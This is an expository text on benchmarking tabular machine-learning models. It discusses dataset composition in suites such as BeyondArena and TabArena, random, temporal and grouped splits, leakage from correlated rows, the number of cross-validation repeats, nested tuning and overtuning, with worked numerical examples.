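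These proportions may be a poor match for company data. *Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks* (2026) found that text strings, including codes and identifiers, are the dominant type of data in its company tasks, unlike in public suites. The company data also had less varied columns and more drift (changes in the inputs between training and use). A company with similar data should probably give the text, many-category and temporal rows of the table more weight than BeyondArena's overall ranking does.

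### Large datasets behind other effects

A sub-benchmark can look hard for foundation models only because it contains many large datasets. In BeyondArena, 57% of the temporal datasets are large, compared with 8% of the rest. Large datasets also make up 35% of the datasets with many columns, compared with 4% of the rest, and 43% of those with many-category columns, compared with 8% of the rest.

To separate the effects, *Beyond IID* took the rank of the best foundation model on each dataset, out of 28 entries, and fitted a regression on eight yes-or-no properties:

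$$r_d = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{8} \beta_j x_{dj} + \varepsilon_d$$

Here $x_{dj}$ is 1 if dataset $d$ has property $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_j$ is the number of places the best foundation model drops in the ranking when a dataset has property $j$ and the other properties stay the same.

| Property | Places lost, property alone | Places lost, others held fixed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
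| Large | 9.33 | 7.98 | 4.68 to 11.27 |
| Grouped split | 6.35 | 5.94 | 3.22 to 8.66 |
| Many-category column | 4.23 | 1.87 | −0.99 to 4.73 |
| Temporal split | 3.78 | 0.18 | −2.77 to 3.12 |
| More than 100 columns | 2.44 | −0.64 | −2.34 to 1.07 |

Only size and grouping remain significant. The tiny, small and text properties had no significant effect either. Temporal datasets are large 49 percentage points more often than the others, and being large worsens the rank by about 8 places, so size alone should make temporal datasets look about $0.49 \times 8 = 3.9$ places worse, close to the observed 3.78. The same calculation gives 2.5 places for datasets with many columns, compared with an observed 2.44.

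This result doesn't show that temporal splits are harmless to foundation models. The interval reaches 3.1 places, and only nine of the 21 temporal datasets have fewer than 100,000 rows, so there is little data for estimating the effect. The regression also assumes that effects add up, so it can't detect a property that matters only on large tables. The abstract of *Beyond IID* lists non-IID, large and high-dimensional data as the areas where traditional models dominate. That matches the averages, but the regression gives no reason to think that having many columns is itself the problem.

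### Models that could not run

Some models can't produce a score for every dataset. BeyondArena ran two foundation models, TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT, only on datasets with up to 100,000 training rows. TabPFN-2.6 was pretrained for tables up to that size. TabDPT looks up similar training rows for each prediction and would have needed eight million passes through the network to cross-validate on a million rows. BeyondArena filled in the missing results with the scores of an untuned random forest.

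This has a visible effect on the ranking. Untuned random forest averages rank 20 of 27 over the suite. If it ranks about the same on the 22 large datasets, then TabPFN-2.6, whose overall mean rank is 8.9, must average about

$$\frac{142 \times 8.9 - 22 \times 20}{120} \approx 6.9$$

on the other 120. RealMLP averages 7.2 overall and is strongest on large datasets, so its average on the 120 should be somewhat worse than that. On this rough estimate, RealMLP leads on all 142 datasets and TabPFN-2.6 leads on the 120 that it could process.

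Filling in scores for models that fail to run is defensible, since someone with 500,000 rows still needs predictions, and leaving out the failures would favor models that can't run on hard cases. Using the score of an untuned random forest is harsh, though, because someone whose first choice can't run would more likely use tuned boosted trees.

The filled-in scores don't cause the size effect in the regression, which leaves them out and relies on TabICLv2 and the newer TabPFN-3 for large datasets. The regression's conclusions are the same when those scores are included. Grouping also remains significant on the 120 smaller datasets alone, with a loss of 5.6 places.

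A newer model, TabPFN-3.5, gives a different result on the smaller tables. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by its developer, Prior Labs, ranks it first overall on BeyondArena, though tuned and ensembled neural networks still lead on grouped, temporal and large datasets. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, it also matches the best of the other models on grouped and temporal data. The evidence on grouped data is weaker, because Prior Labs let its models see the group identifier on some datasets where BeyondArena's standard procedure removes it.

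Leaving out missing results can also distort a ranking, especially when the leading models are close. *TabBioMed* (2026) compared 21 models on 94 biomedical datasets, and foundation models took the leading places, with mean ranks between 8.0 and 8.6. TabDPT ran on all 94 datasets and has a mean rank of 8.37, while RealTabPFNv2.5 ran on only 84 and has a mean rank of 8.05. If that average covers only the 84, and the model would have come 15th on the ten it missed, its mean rank over all 94 would be 8.8, behind TabDPT.

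### How far rankings move when the datasets change

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) named this problem and showed on several common benchmark setups that choosing different tasks could be enough to change the relative performance of algorithms significantly. They also worried that a field would drift towards whatever happened to score well on its benchmarks.

Recent comparisons of foundation models show smaller changes in ranking. *TabReliBench* (2026) found largely the same top models on its datasets as on TabArena, but several had swapped places. This may be because developers fitted their models to TabArena, or because the datasets and evaluation rules differ. The comparison can't show which.

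Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, measures how much of a ranking would survive a change of tasks. It splits the variance of the scores into stable differences between models, $\sigma_m^2$; the interaction between models and tasks, $\sigma_{mt}^2$, which is large when different models are good at different tasks; and sampling error from the test rows, $\sigma_e^2$. With $T$ tasks and $n$ test rows per task, the reliability of a ranking is

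$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{mt}^2/T + \sigma_e^2/(Tn)}$$

A common threshold for reliable measurement is 0.80. *Are Tabular Foundation Model Rankings Reliable?* applied this analysis to up to 35 models on 14 datasets from RelBench and DBInfer, each with its own prediction tasks. Only two datasets passed the threshold. On the rel-stack dataset, the interaction accounted for 81.2% of the variance.

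If stable model differences account for another 10% and we ignore sampling error, the reliability with three tasks is $0.10 / (0.10 + 0.812/3) = 0.27$, and it takes 33 tasks to reach 0.80. More test rows would not help, because the interaction term doesn't contain $n$. Consistent with this, removing 80% to 99% of the test rows in the study's simulations did not change the rankings much. The study covers few tasks per dataset, however, and a suite of 142 datasets averages over much more of the interaction.

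The interaction also shows up on TabArena. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) calls a model irreplaceable on a dataset if it is significantly better there than every other model. Of 27 models, nine were irreplaceable on at least one of the 51 datasets. CatBoost was among them, although it fell well behind on many other datasets. RealMLP ranked first when TabArena came out, but it was never irreplaceable and was in the group of best models on only two datasets. The significance tests treat overlapping training sets as independent evidence, so nine may be an overcount.

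If tasks differ widely, a small subset has to be chosen well. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, looked for subsets that preserve the ranking from a full suite, using only descriptions of the datasets, not model results. One of their methods starts with the most unusual dataset and keeps adding whichever is farthest from those already chosen, so that the subset covers the whole range of datasets. On 112 time-series classification datasets, their best method reached a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking using only five datasets. On 30 recommender-system datasets, however, careful selection was hardly better than random choice. They suggest that success depends on the size of the benchmark and on how well the descriptions capture the differences between datasets.

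A correlation of 0.95 still allows large changes at the top of the ranking. With 20 models, the first and the sixth could trade places and the correlation would still be 0.96. Five datasets may therefore be enough to drop weak models early in development, but not to identify the best one. The subset also inherits any bias in the full suite, because it is chosen to reproduce the full ranking.

### Predicting the winner from a dataset's properties

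In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of measurable dataset properties on TabArena's 51 datasets to see whether a few could tell a user which model family to try. They counted an association only if it survived a correction for the number of tests and kept its sign when they resampled the datasets. They then tried to predict the winner on each dataset using the other 50.

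No dataset property held up in the comparison of neural networks with trees, as in the earlier study of TabArena. In the comparison of foundation models with all others, only a measure of how unevenly information is spread over the columns held up, but it predicted the winner no better than always guessing the family that wins more often. The one useful result was that the foundation model TabICLv2 did better relative to another, TabPFN-2.6, when the columns were largely redundant. Herre and colleagues supported this with an experiment in which many irrelevant, independent columns hurt TabICLv2 more, and near-copies of the same columns mostly closed the gap.

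In BeyondArena, by contrast, the number of rows has a correlation of 0.60 with the advantage of boosted trees over foundation models. The two results are compatible because almost all of TabArena's datasets have fewer than 100,000 rows, so size hardly varies in the region where it matters and can't explain much. The simple rule about size therefore holds across a wide range of table sizes, but within the range that TabArena covers, a user has to try several families.

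Searching benchmark results for the kinds of dataset that favour a model can turn up advantages that are due to chance. *Beyond Average Leaderboards* reports on LATTICE, a foundation model that links similar rows in a graph. On 413 datasets, LATTICE trailed TabPFN-2.5 by 6.8 points on macro-F1, a classification score that weights all classes equally. It led by 3.7 to 10.1 points on datasets with many rows per column and moderately balanced classes. This lead may reflect a real strength, but the paper identified the favourable group using results from the same 413 datasets, and a weaker model will usually lead on some group by chance. Results on new datasets of that kind would be more convincing.

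### Trees against neural networks

Researchers long disagreed about whether boosted trees or neural networks work better on tabular data, and much of the disagreement came from which datasets they used. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) found that tree-based models performed better on medium-sized datasets after extensive tuning of both kinds of model, even without counting the slower training of networks. In *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023) compared 19 algorithms on 176 datasets and linked the gap between the two families to dataset properties such as size and irregular distributions. They also released the 36 "hardest" datasets as a suite. Of the 19 algorithms, an early version of TabPFN performed best on average, even though it could use at most about 3,000 training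 rows.

Later work has weakened the claims that tree models perform best and that simple dataset properties explain when they do. Herre and colleagues say the associations that McElfresh and colleagues reported disappear under stricter evaluation. *OmniTabBench* (2026) ran a few models from each family on 3,030 datasets and found no universal winner. On TabArena, trees and conventional neural networks now perform about equally well. In the November 2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax*, TabM has an Elo rating of 1,171 and CatBoost has 1,169, both tuned and ensembled, with uncertainties of roughly 25 points.

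Foundation models are now well ahead of trees and conventional networks on the kind of data that TabArena contains. On its leaderboard, the recent foundation model Kumo-Tabular has a rating of 1,957 with default settings and beats the other methods 95% of the time on average, compared with 56% for TabM and CatBoost. *TabFM* (2026) reports that another foundation model also outperforms tuned trees and networks on TabArena. Trees and conventional networks still compete for first place mainly on large tables, on groups absent from the training data and on columns with many categories.

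## How each dataset is split for training and testing

BeyondArena classifies its datasets as random, temporal or grouped, according to how the test rows should differ from the training rows. That depends on what someone will use the predictions for, so two people can need different splits of the same table. *Beyond IID* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both have a file of transactions. Alice wants to know which past transactions were fraudulent. Bob wants to block fraud as it happens, so he needs predictions for future transactions.

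Alice should use a random split, because the transactions she has to check come from the same period as the ones she has labels for. Bob should use a temporal split, in which every test row is later than every training row. With a random split, his training rows would include transactions from the same weeks as the test rows. A model could then learn that one merchant had a run of fraud in early March, which helps on other rows from early March but not on next month's transactions. Bob's scores would be too high, especially for models that are good at picking up such short-lived patterns. A temporal split would make Alice's scores too low, because it would test her models on a change over time that her work never involves.

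A grouped split puts all the rows from one source, such as a patient, a customer or a hospital, in the same set, either training or test. It suits tasks that require predictions for new sources. The label may apply to the whole group, as when a bank decides from a set of transactions whether a customer is a fraudster, or to each row, as when a model trained on ten hospitals predicts outcomes for individual patients in an eleventh.

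When a table has both dates and groups, splitting it by date can still put rows from the same group in both the training and test sets. For example, last month's customers may reappear in this month's test rows. This overlap is appropriate if a bank will serve the same customers next month, but not if it wants to assess applicants it has never met.

Older suites mostly did not account for these distinctions. Erickson and colleagues had to drop many datasets at TabArena's last filter, and they conclude from this that earlier benchmarks used random splits inappropriately.

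### When cross-validation gives the right answer

Researchers often assume that ordinary cross-validation fails whenever rows are correlated, for example when each patient contributes several rows. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, show that this is too strict. They prove that cross-validation is unbiased, for the training size it uses, if

$$P(\text{held-out rows},\ \text{training rows}) = P(\text{future rows},\ \text{training rows})$$

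where $P$ is the joint distribution. Rows from one patient may resemble each other as closely as they like, provided that future rows will resemble the training rows to the same degree. Rabinowicz and Rosset proved this for squared error. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extended it to any loss.

A small example shows how much depends on this condition. Suppose the severity of a disease on recording $j$ of patient $i$ is

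$$y_{ij} = 50 + b_i + e_{ij}$$

where the personal offset $b_i$ has a standard deviation of 8 points and the noise $e_{ij}$ has one of 3 points. A model has trained on dozens of recordings per patient. It finds the training patient whose voice is most like the new recording and predicts that patient's average score.

| Test recording comes from | Prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A patient in the training data | That patient's average | $3^2 = 9$ |
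| A new patient | Some other patient's average | $8^2 + 8^2 + 3^2 = 137$ |
| A new patient | The overall average, ignoring the recording | $8^2 + 3^2 = 73$ |

Under a random split, the model's error is 9, which is the right estimate for a clinic that will go on monitoring the same patients. For new patients, the error is 137, and the clinic would do better to ignore the recordings and always predict the overall average.

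Yuval and Rosset also offer a way to repair the estimate when the split does not match the use. For squared error, they add to the cross-validation score twice the difference between two covariances:

$$w = 2\,\text{Cov}(\hat y, y)_{\text{held-out rows}} - 2\,\text{Cov}(\hat y, y)_{\text{future rows}}$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction. In the example, the covariance is $8^2 = 64$ for patients in the training data and 0 for new ones, so $w = 128$ and the corrected score is $9 + 128 = 137$. With real data, researchers have to estimate these covariances from an assumed model of how the rows depend on each other, and a wrong model gives a wrong correction. A suite with enough groups can avoid the assumption by holding out whole groups. The correction is more useful for a table with only a handful of hospitals or regions.

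### What the wrong split does to scores and rankings

A wrong split can change the ranking of models, because it may not raise every model's score by the same amount. *Beyond IID* ran six models on two grouped datasets, musk and sat11, with both grouped and random splits, and compared the rankings. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, was 0.60 on musk and 0.49 on sat11. Ignoring ties, about one pair in five swapped places on musk and one in four on sat11.

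On musk, the random split made the task so easy that almost every model had an error of 0. The order of models that all score perfectly is mostly arbitrary, so the random split probably made the ranking meaningless there more than it favoured particular models. On sat11, the task became much easier but not trivial, so its lower tau is more worrying. Two datasets picked as examples can't show how large the effect usually is.

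Splitting rows at random can leak information between the training and test sets when several rows come from the same person. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) measured this leakage in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, using 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of whom had Parkinson's disease. Each person contributed six or seven recordings. An elastic net, a linear model with penalties that shrink its weights, had an AUC of 0.892 when recordings were split at random and 0.780 when all of a person's recordings were kept on the same side of the split.

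Those two set-ups also differed in test set size and in how the model weighted the two classes, so Datta and Miranda Soberanis ran a second comparison that changed only the grouping. The AUC fell further, from 0.892 to 0.693. The 95% interval for the difference is wide, from 0.09 to 0.33, because there were only 32 people. The voice recordings carry some information about the disease, but much less than the random split suggested.

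In a second dataset, 42 patients made about 140 recordings each, and the task was to predict a severity score. The measure was $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. $R^2$ fell from 0.105 with random splits to −0.037 with grouped ones. The model relied most on age, which differs between patients but hardly changes across one patient's recordings, and Datta and Miranda Soberanis conclude that with random splits it had largely learned to identify individual patients. A random forest did far worse on the grouped splits, with an $R^2$ of −0.483. That would fit the example above, since a more flexible model can memorise individual patients more thoroughly and then apply their scores to new patients.

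Running more splits does not solve this problem. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that repeating a split by rows gives a stable estimate of the wrong quantity. They also warn against treating the number of rows as the sample size. If 30 people contribute 600 segments of brain recordings, a claim about new people has a sample size of 30.

Researchers who group rows correctly can still fail to vary the split between repeats. Many reshuffle the rows and then call GroupKFold, a function in the Python library scikit-learn that assigns groups to folds by size, without any randomness. Datta and Miranda Soberanis reshuffled the voice data ten times and got the same folds each time, so ten repeats made this way all use one partition. When they switched to a version that shuffles the groups, the AUC varied across ten different partitions with a standard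 deviation of 0.063.

Information can also leak when a researcher uses the labels before splitting. The audit's third dataset has 59 people and 22,277 measurements of gene activity per person. When Datta and Miranda Soberanis used everyone's diagnosis to pick the 50 measurements that best separated patients from healthy people before splitting the data, the AUC was 0.998, compared with 0.711 when they picked the 50 using only the training rows. Picking measurements by how much they varied, without using the diagnoses, did not inflate the AUC. A grouped split would not have helped, because each person has only one row.

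### How many splits

After choosing the right kind of split, a suite builder has to decide how many to run. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the score from a single split and $c$ the covariance between the scores of two splits. The average over $K$ random splits has variance

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean of } K \text{ splits}) = \frac{s^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,c$$

The first term shrinks towards zero as $K$ grows, and the second grows towards $c$. The covariance doesn't vanish because every split reuses the same rows. If the table contains unusually many hard cases, they keep appearing in the test sets and all the scores come out too low, an error that only new data can remove.

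A common approximation sets $c$ to $s^2$ times the fraction of rows in the test set. (The corrected t-test, discussed later, uses the same approximation.) If the standard deviation of a single split is 4 points and each test set holds 20% of the rows, then $s^2 = 16$ and $c = 3.2$. The standard deviation of the average is then 2.4 points with 5 splits, 2.0 with 20 and 1.8 with 200. By this estimate, there is little reason to use many more than 5 splits.

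Eve and colleagues tested whether that is true. Measuring an estimate's error requires knowing the true value, so they drew small study sets from large data sources. In each run of their main simulation, they drew a new study set and split it at random up to 200 times, with 1,000 rows for training and 250 for testing. They used a separate set of 100,000 rows to calculate the true risk of every trained predictor almost exactly. They repeated this 1,000 times and measured how much the cross-validated scores differed from the true values.

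They express the result as a sample gain, the number of times larger a single test set would have to be to give the same precision as $K$ splits. A gain of 5 means the scores were as precise as those from one split with 1,250 test rows. After 200 splits, the gain was about 5 for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and for a forest of randomised trees. It was about 10 for a small neural network and reached 15 for random features, a method that fits a ridge regression to 50 random transformations of the columns and draws new ones every time it trains.

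A gain of 15 is equivalent to 3,750 test rows, although each study set had only 1,250 rows. This is possible because part of the noise comes from the individual predictor. One trained network can get a row wrong that another, trained on slightly different rows, gets right. Repeated splits average over many predictors as well as many rows, while a larger test set still tests a single predictor. Ridge regression gives almost the same predictor each time, so extra splits mostly repeat the same errors on the same rows.

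On real data, Eve and colleagues ran up to 20 splits with image classifiers on tissue scans and language models on restaurant and shop reviews. The sample gain reached about 11, and it was still rising after 5 splits in every experiment. This is good evidence that 5 splits are often too few, though it covers only two kinds of real data, neither of them tabular. Eve and colleagues subtract each predictor's own true risk when they compute the gain, so it excludes the variation that comes from some training sets giving better predictors than others. The uncertainty about an algorithm's expected risk may therefore not shrink by the same factor.

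Retraining on one fixed split with different random seeds averages out variation between training runs, but not the effect of which rows landed in the test set. It makes no difference for algorithms without internal randomness.

### Deciding when to stop

Each extra split costs a full round of training, including any tuning. Eve and colleagues therefore propose a way to predict from the first few splits whether more will help. After three splits, the researcher takes the rows that two splits both held out and computes the correlation between the two predictors' losses on those rows. The average over all pairs of splits, multiplied by the test fraction, is the redundancy $\omega$. The expected gain is approximately

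$$G_K \approx \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,\omega}$$

If two predictors always make the same errors, the correlation is 1. With a test fraction of 20%, $\omega$ is then 0.2, and the formula gives a gain of 4.2 after 20 splits and 4.9 after 200. The measured values for ridge regression were 4.1 and 4.8. If the correlation is only 0.25, $\omega$ is 0.05 and the gain after 20 splits is about 10. Further splits may therefore be worth the computation when redundancy is low, but high redundancy is a reason to stop.

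In 663 simulated set-ups, the redundancy after three splits had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the gain after 20 splits. Those values were averages over many runs, but a researcher has only one run. On a separate set of 243 simulated set-ups, the redundancy from a single run had a correlation of −0.65 with the logarithm of the gain after 200 splits, or −0.73 if measured after five splits. No run in the highest third for redundancy reached a gain of 8 after 20 splits. The rule seems reliable enough to exclude large gains, but not to predict the gain closely.

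The rule also has limits for benchmark suites. It requires a score that is an average over rows, which excludes AUC, the score TabArena and BeyondArena use for two-class tasks. If each algorithm stopped at a different point, the algorithms would also no longer share the same splits. A suite could instead use the rule to set one number of splits per dataset, based on the algorithm with the lowest redundancy.

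### A model that wins most splits and has the worse average

Averaging over many splits can also change which algorithm comes first. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 reviews to predict the number of stars. BERT had slightly better average accuracy, but XLM-RoBERTa won roughly 70 to 85% of single-split comparisons, even with a much larger test set. XLM-RoBERTa was usually a little better, but its average was lower because its training occasionally failed and it scored very badly.

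Suppose model A gets 60% accuracy on four splits out of five and 20% on the fifth, averaging 52%, while model B always gets 55%. B has the better average, but it beats A on a single split only when A fails, which happens 20% of the time. If failures are independent, B ranks first 67% of the time when results are averaged over five splits, and 79% of the time over 20. More test rows would not help, because they only measure more precisely whether this training run failed.

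The real difference was smaller than in this example, and BERT ranked first in only 56% of runs with 20 splits, compared with 24% with a single split. It is debatable whether users should prefer BERT. BERT has the lower expected risk, and anyone who retrains automatically without looking at the result should prefer it. But someone who checks each trained model on validation rows would notice a failure and train again, so XLM-RoBERTa may be the better choice for them.

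### The schedules that suites use

Small datasets need the most careful splitting, and they are common. Eve and colleagues found that among the most-used 20% of OpenML's datasets, more than half have fewer than 1,000 rows. But of the 13 earlier benchmarks that Erickson and colleagues reviewed, five used a single outer split for every dataset. TabArena and BeyondArena both repeat three-fold cross-validation with new random folds, using more repeats on smaller datasets.

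| Size of dataset | Outer splits in TabArena | Outer splits in BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 500 training rows | not admitted | 20 × 3 = 60 |
| 500 to 2,500 rows | 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| 2,500 to 250,000 rows | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| More than 250,000 training rows, up to 1.25 million rows in all | not admitted | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| More than 1.25 million rows | not admitted | 1 |

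(For the 2,500-row threshold, TabArena counts all rows and BeyondArena only the training rows.) Using more rounds on smaller datasets makes sense because training on 400 rows takes little compute and the results are much noisier. The measured accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard deviation of 4 points on 100 test rows and 0.4 points on 10,000. But one complete round of three folds tests every row, so later rounds help mainly with algorithms whose predictors change from one training set to the next.

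Both suites run every algorithm on the same splits and store the splits with the data so that algorithms added later can use them too. Sharing splits can greatly reduce the noise in a comparison. Suppose the scores of two algorithms each have a standard deviation of 2 points across splits. If the algorithms run on different splits, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4 + 4} = 2.8$ points. Sharing the splits reduces this to $\sqrt{4 + 4 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 4} = 1.3$ points if the scores have a correlation of 0.8.

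For classification, BeyondArena also stratifies its random and grouped splits, keeping the class proportions nearly equal across folds. In a table with 300 rows and 9 positive cases, a random fold could contain one positive case or none, while a stratified fold contains three. Eve and colleagues found that stratifying made almost no difference when the classes were balanced and the networks had learned something, but it halved the variance of the accuracy for one network that often predicted the same class for nearly every image. They recommend stratifying because it takes almost no extra work, but not as a replacement for repeated splits. Stratification is less exact with grouped data because each group has to stay in one fold. The Parkinson's voice data include 8 healthy people, so some of the five folds can contain only one of them.

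Temporal datasets need their own schedule because random splits would let models train on data from after the test period. BeyondArena's curators choose a test horizon that suits the application and move it back step by step. For example, suppose a lender has 24 months of data and wants predictions for the next three months. The first split trains on months 1 to 21 and tests on months 22 to 24, and the second trains on months 1 to 18 and tests on months 19 to 21. Every split must train on at least half of the data, so if each month has the same number of rows, the last split trains on months 1 to 12. This gives four splits, far fewer than a random schedule could provide, and those that test on earlier months train on less data than the lender will have.

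### Lite and Core

The experiments behind BeyondArena took about 16 years of computing time and cost around $50,000. Because full runs are expensive, BeyondArena and TabArena both offer cheaper versions. TabArena-Lite keeps every dataset but uses only the first outer split of each. Erickson and colleagues intend it for academic studies and for deciding which new models to add to TabArena first.

*Beyond IID* measured the effect of using only one split per dataset. A model's win rate over the whole suite changed by well under one percentage point on average, but win rates on several individual datasets changed by more than 20 points, which is close to what random rankings would give.

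BeyondArena-Core spends extra splits only where the ranking is unstable. For each dataset, the curators ranked the models on every split and computed the average correlation $\rho$ between the rankings from two splits. A formula from educational testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, then gives the number of splits $k$ needed for a target reliability $\Phi$, which Core sets at 0.8:

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\Phi\,(1-\rho)}{\rho\,(1-\Phi)} \right\rceil$$

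The brackets mean rounding up, and $k$ cannot exceed the dataset's number of splits. If two splits usually agree closely, with $\rho = 0.9$, one split is enough. The dataset needs 4 splits at $\rho = 0.5$ and 16 at $\rho = 0.2$. Core takes about a fifth of the compute of the full benchmark, and the average shift in win rates stayed below 10 points on every dataset. *Beyond IID* recommends Core for any study that reports results per dataset.

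$\rho$ depends on which models are compared. A few weak models that come last on every split raise the correlation even if the order of the leading models is mostly luck, so someone comparing the top three models on one dataset may need more splits than Core provides. Splits of one table also agree more with each other than with a fresh sample of the same size, because they share most of their training rows. Core reproduces the ranking that all the splits would give, but on a table of 300 rows that ranking could still change with 300 new rows.

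## Tuning, computing budgets and pretraining: equal treatment of model families

The outer split determines which rows an algorithm may train on, but model families use those rows differently. A linear model has few settings to tune, a neural network has many, and a foundation model often has none. A benchmark can unfairly favor one family by letting it tune on the rows used to score it. The computing budget and data preparation can also favor one family unfairly.

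### Why the best validation score is too high

Suppose a researcher tries $m$ settings of an algorithm, scores each by cross-validation on the whole table and reports the best score. That score tends to be too high because the winning setting is partly lucky. For example, if every setting has a true accuracy of 80%, and the errors in the measured scores are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1 point, the reported accuracy averages 81.5% after 10 trials, 82.0% after 25, 82.7% after 200 and 83.2% after 1,000. The inflation keeps growing with the number of trials, but more and more slowly.

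Real searches differ from this example in two ways. All settings share the same validation rows, so their errors partly move together, and the shared part doesn't affect which setting wins. If it makes up three quarters of the error variance, the inflation halves. Settings also differ in quality. Let $t$ be the standard deviation of their true accuracies and $s$ that of the unshared errors. The part of the winner's apparent lead over an average setting that comes from luck is then

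$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + t^2}$$

With $s = t = 1$ point and 200 trials, the selected configuration is 1.9 points better than average, but the score used to select it shows a gain of 3.9 points, about twice the real benefit of tuning.

Cawley and Talbot (2010) gave the classic demonstration in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They used kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a row's similarity to the training rows and here had only two settings to tune. The first protocol tuned once on all the rows and then ran ten-fold cross-validation with the settings fixed, while the second tuned afresh inside every training part. The first gave a lower error on all 13 datasets, and on 11 of them the difference was more than twice its standard error. On the breast cancer data, the error was 26.3% under the first protocol and 27.5% under the second.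 When Cawley and Talbot compared kernel ridge regression with two similar algorithms under a fair protocol, the three differed by at most 0.2 points on that dataset.

The inflation can also change the ranking. Many papers had taken a shortcut with these 13 datasets. They tuned on the first five splits and used the median of each setting on every split. When Cawley and Talbot tuned all three algorithms properly, the mean ranks were 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08, so the algorithms performed about equally. When they used the shortcut for kernel ridge regression only, its mean rank improved to 1.23, against 2.38 for each of the others, and the difference became statistically significant.

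Leaked test rows were only part of the cause. Cawley and Talbot repeated the experiment with artificial data and kept all test rows out of tuning, and the shortcut still gave error estimates that were too low. The median of five searches is more stable than the result of any one search, so it hides the error that unreliable tuning adds. The shortcut therefore underestimates error most for the algorithms with the least reliable tuning.

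### Nested cross-validation, counted

The remedy is to repeat the whole search inside every outer training set. Take a table of 1,500 rows in TabArena, which gives a table of this size 30 outer splits:

1. Set aside 500 rows for testing and keep 1,000.
2. Divide the 1,000 rows into eight inner folds of 125.
3. For the default configuration and each of the 200 random ones, train eight times on 875 rows, predicting the remaining 125 each time. Every one of the 1,000 rows now has a validation prediction from a model that did not train on it.
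4. Choose the configuration with the best validation score.
5. Average the predictions of its eight fold models on the 500 test rows and record the score. (Many other protocols retrain the chosen configuration once on all 1,000 rows instead.)
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 for the other 29 outer splits.

Step 3 takes $201 \times 8 = 1{,}608$ fits. Repeating it for 30 outer splits takes $1{,}608 \times 30 = 48{,}240$ fits for one algorithm on one small table, while tuning once on the full table would take 1,608. Seventeen of TabArena's 51 datasets have fewer than 2,500 rows and get 30 outer splits, and the other 34 get nine. That makes 816 outer splits and about 1.3 million fits for each fully tuned algorithm.

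TabArena allows each configuration one hour per outer split for all eight fits combined. Erickson and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of configurations reached this limit. The software for the explainable boosting machine, a tree-based model, ignored the limit, but they kept its results because only a small fraction of its trials were affected. They note that the overruns helped the model.

### When more tuning hurts

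Nested cross-validation gives a fair estimate of how well the search performs, but the search may still pick a bad configuration. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of kernel ridge regression, one with a single scale for all columns and one with a separate scale for each. The second version includes the first as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never be worse. On the heart disease data, with 170 training rows and 13 columns, the second version had a better validation score but a test error of 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the first. The search had so many scales to adjust that it fitted peculiarities of the training rows.

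Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, gave this effect a name and a measure. Let $\lambda^*_t$ be the configuration with the best validation score after $t$ trials, and let $\text{test}(\lambda)$ be a configuration's true error. Overtuning is the amount by which the current choice is worse than the best choice the search had made so far:

$$\text{ot}_t = \text{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{s \le t}\, \text{test}(\lambda^*_s)$$

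Relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement over the first configuration, $\text{test}(\lambda^*_1) - \min_{s \le t} \text{test}(\lambda^*_s)$. Suppose a search starts at a test error of 20%, passes through a configuration with 16% and ends on one with 17%. Its overtuning is 1 point and the largest improvement is 4 points, so relative overtuning is 0.25. If it ends at 21%, relative overtuning is 1.25, and the user would have done better not to tune.

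Schneider and colleagues applied the measure to the published tuning histories of seven large studies. About 60% of searches showed no overtuning, 70% stayed below 0.1, and about 10% exceeded 1. These figures exclude the 38.5% of searches in which tuning barely improved the test score, because the ratio is unstable in those cases. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than 15% of searches ended worse than they began.

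To find out what drives overtuning, they analysed 14,400 searches of 500 random trials each, on ten two-class datasets. The odds of overtuning with 5,000 rows were about half those with 500. Five rounds of five-fold cross-validation cut the odds by 38% compared with a single validation holdout. CatBoost's odds were five times those of the elastic net. The fitted odds rise by a factor of about 1.7 between 25 and 200 trials, then flatten and peak near 380. A longer search also finds better configurations, so the lower odds at 25 trials are not a reason to stop there.

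It is less clear which family overtunes most. CatBoost was the most prone to overtuning in those searches, but McElfresh and colleagues found that boosted trees were fairly robust and neural networks overtuned more. It is safer to conclude that weak validation disadvantages flexible algorithms than that it always disadvantages the same family.

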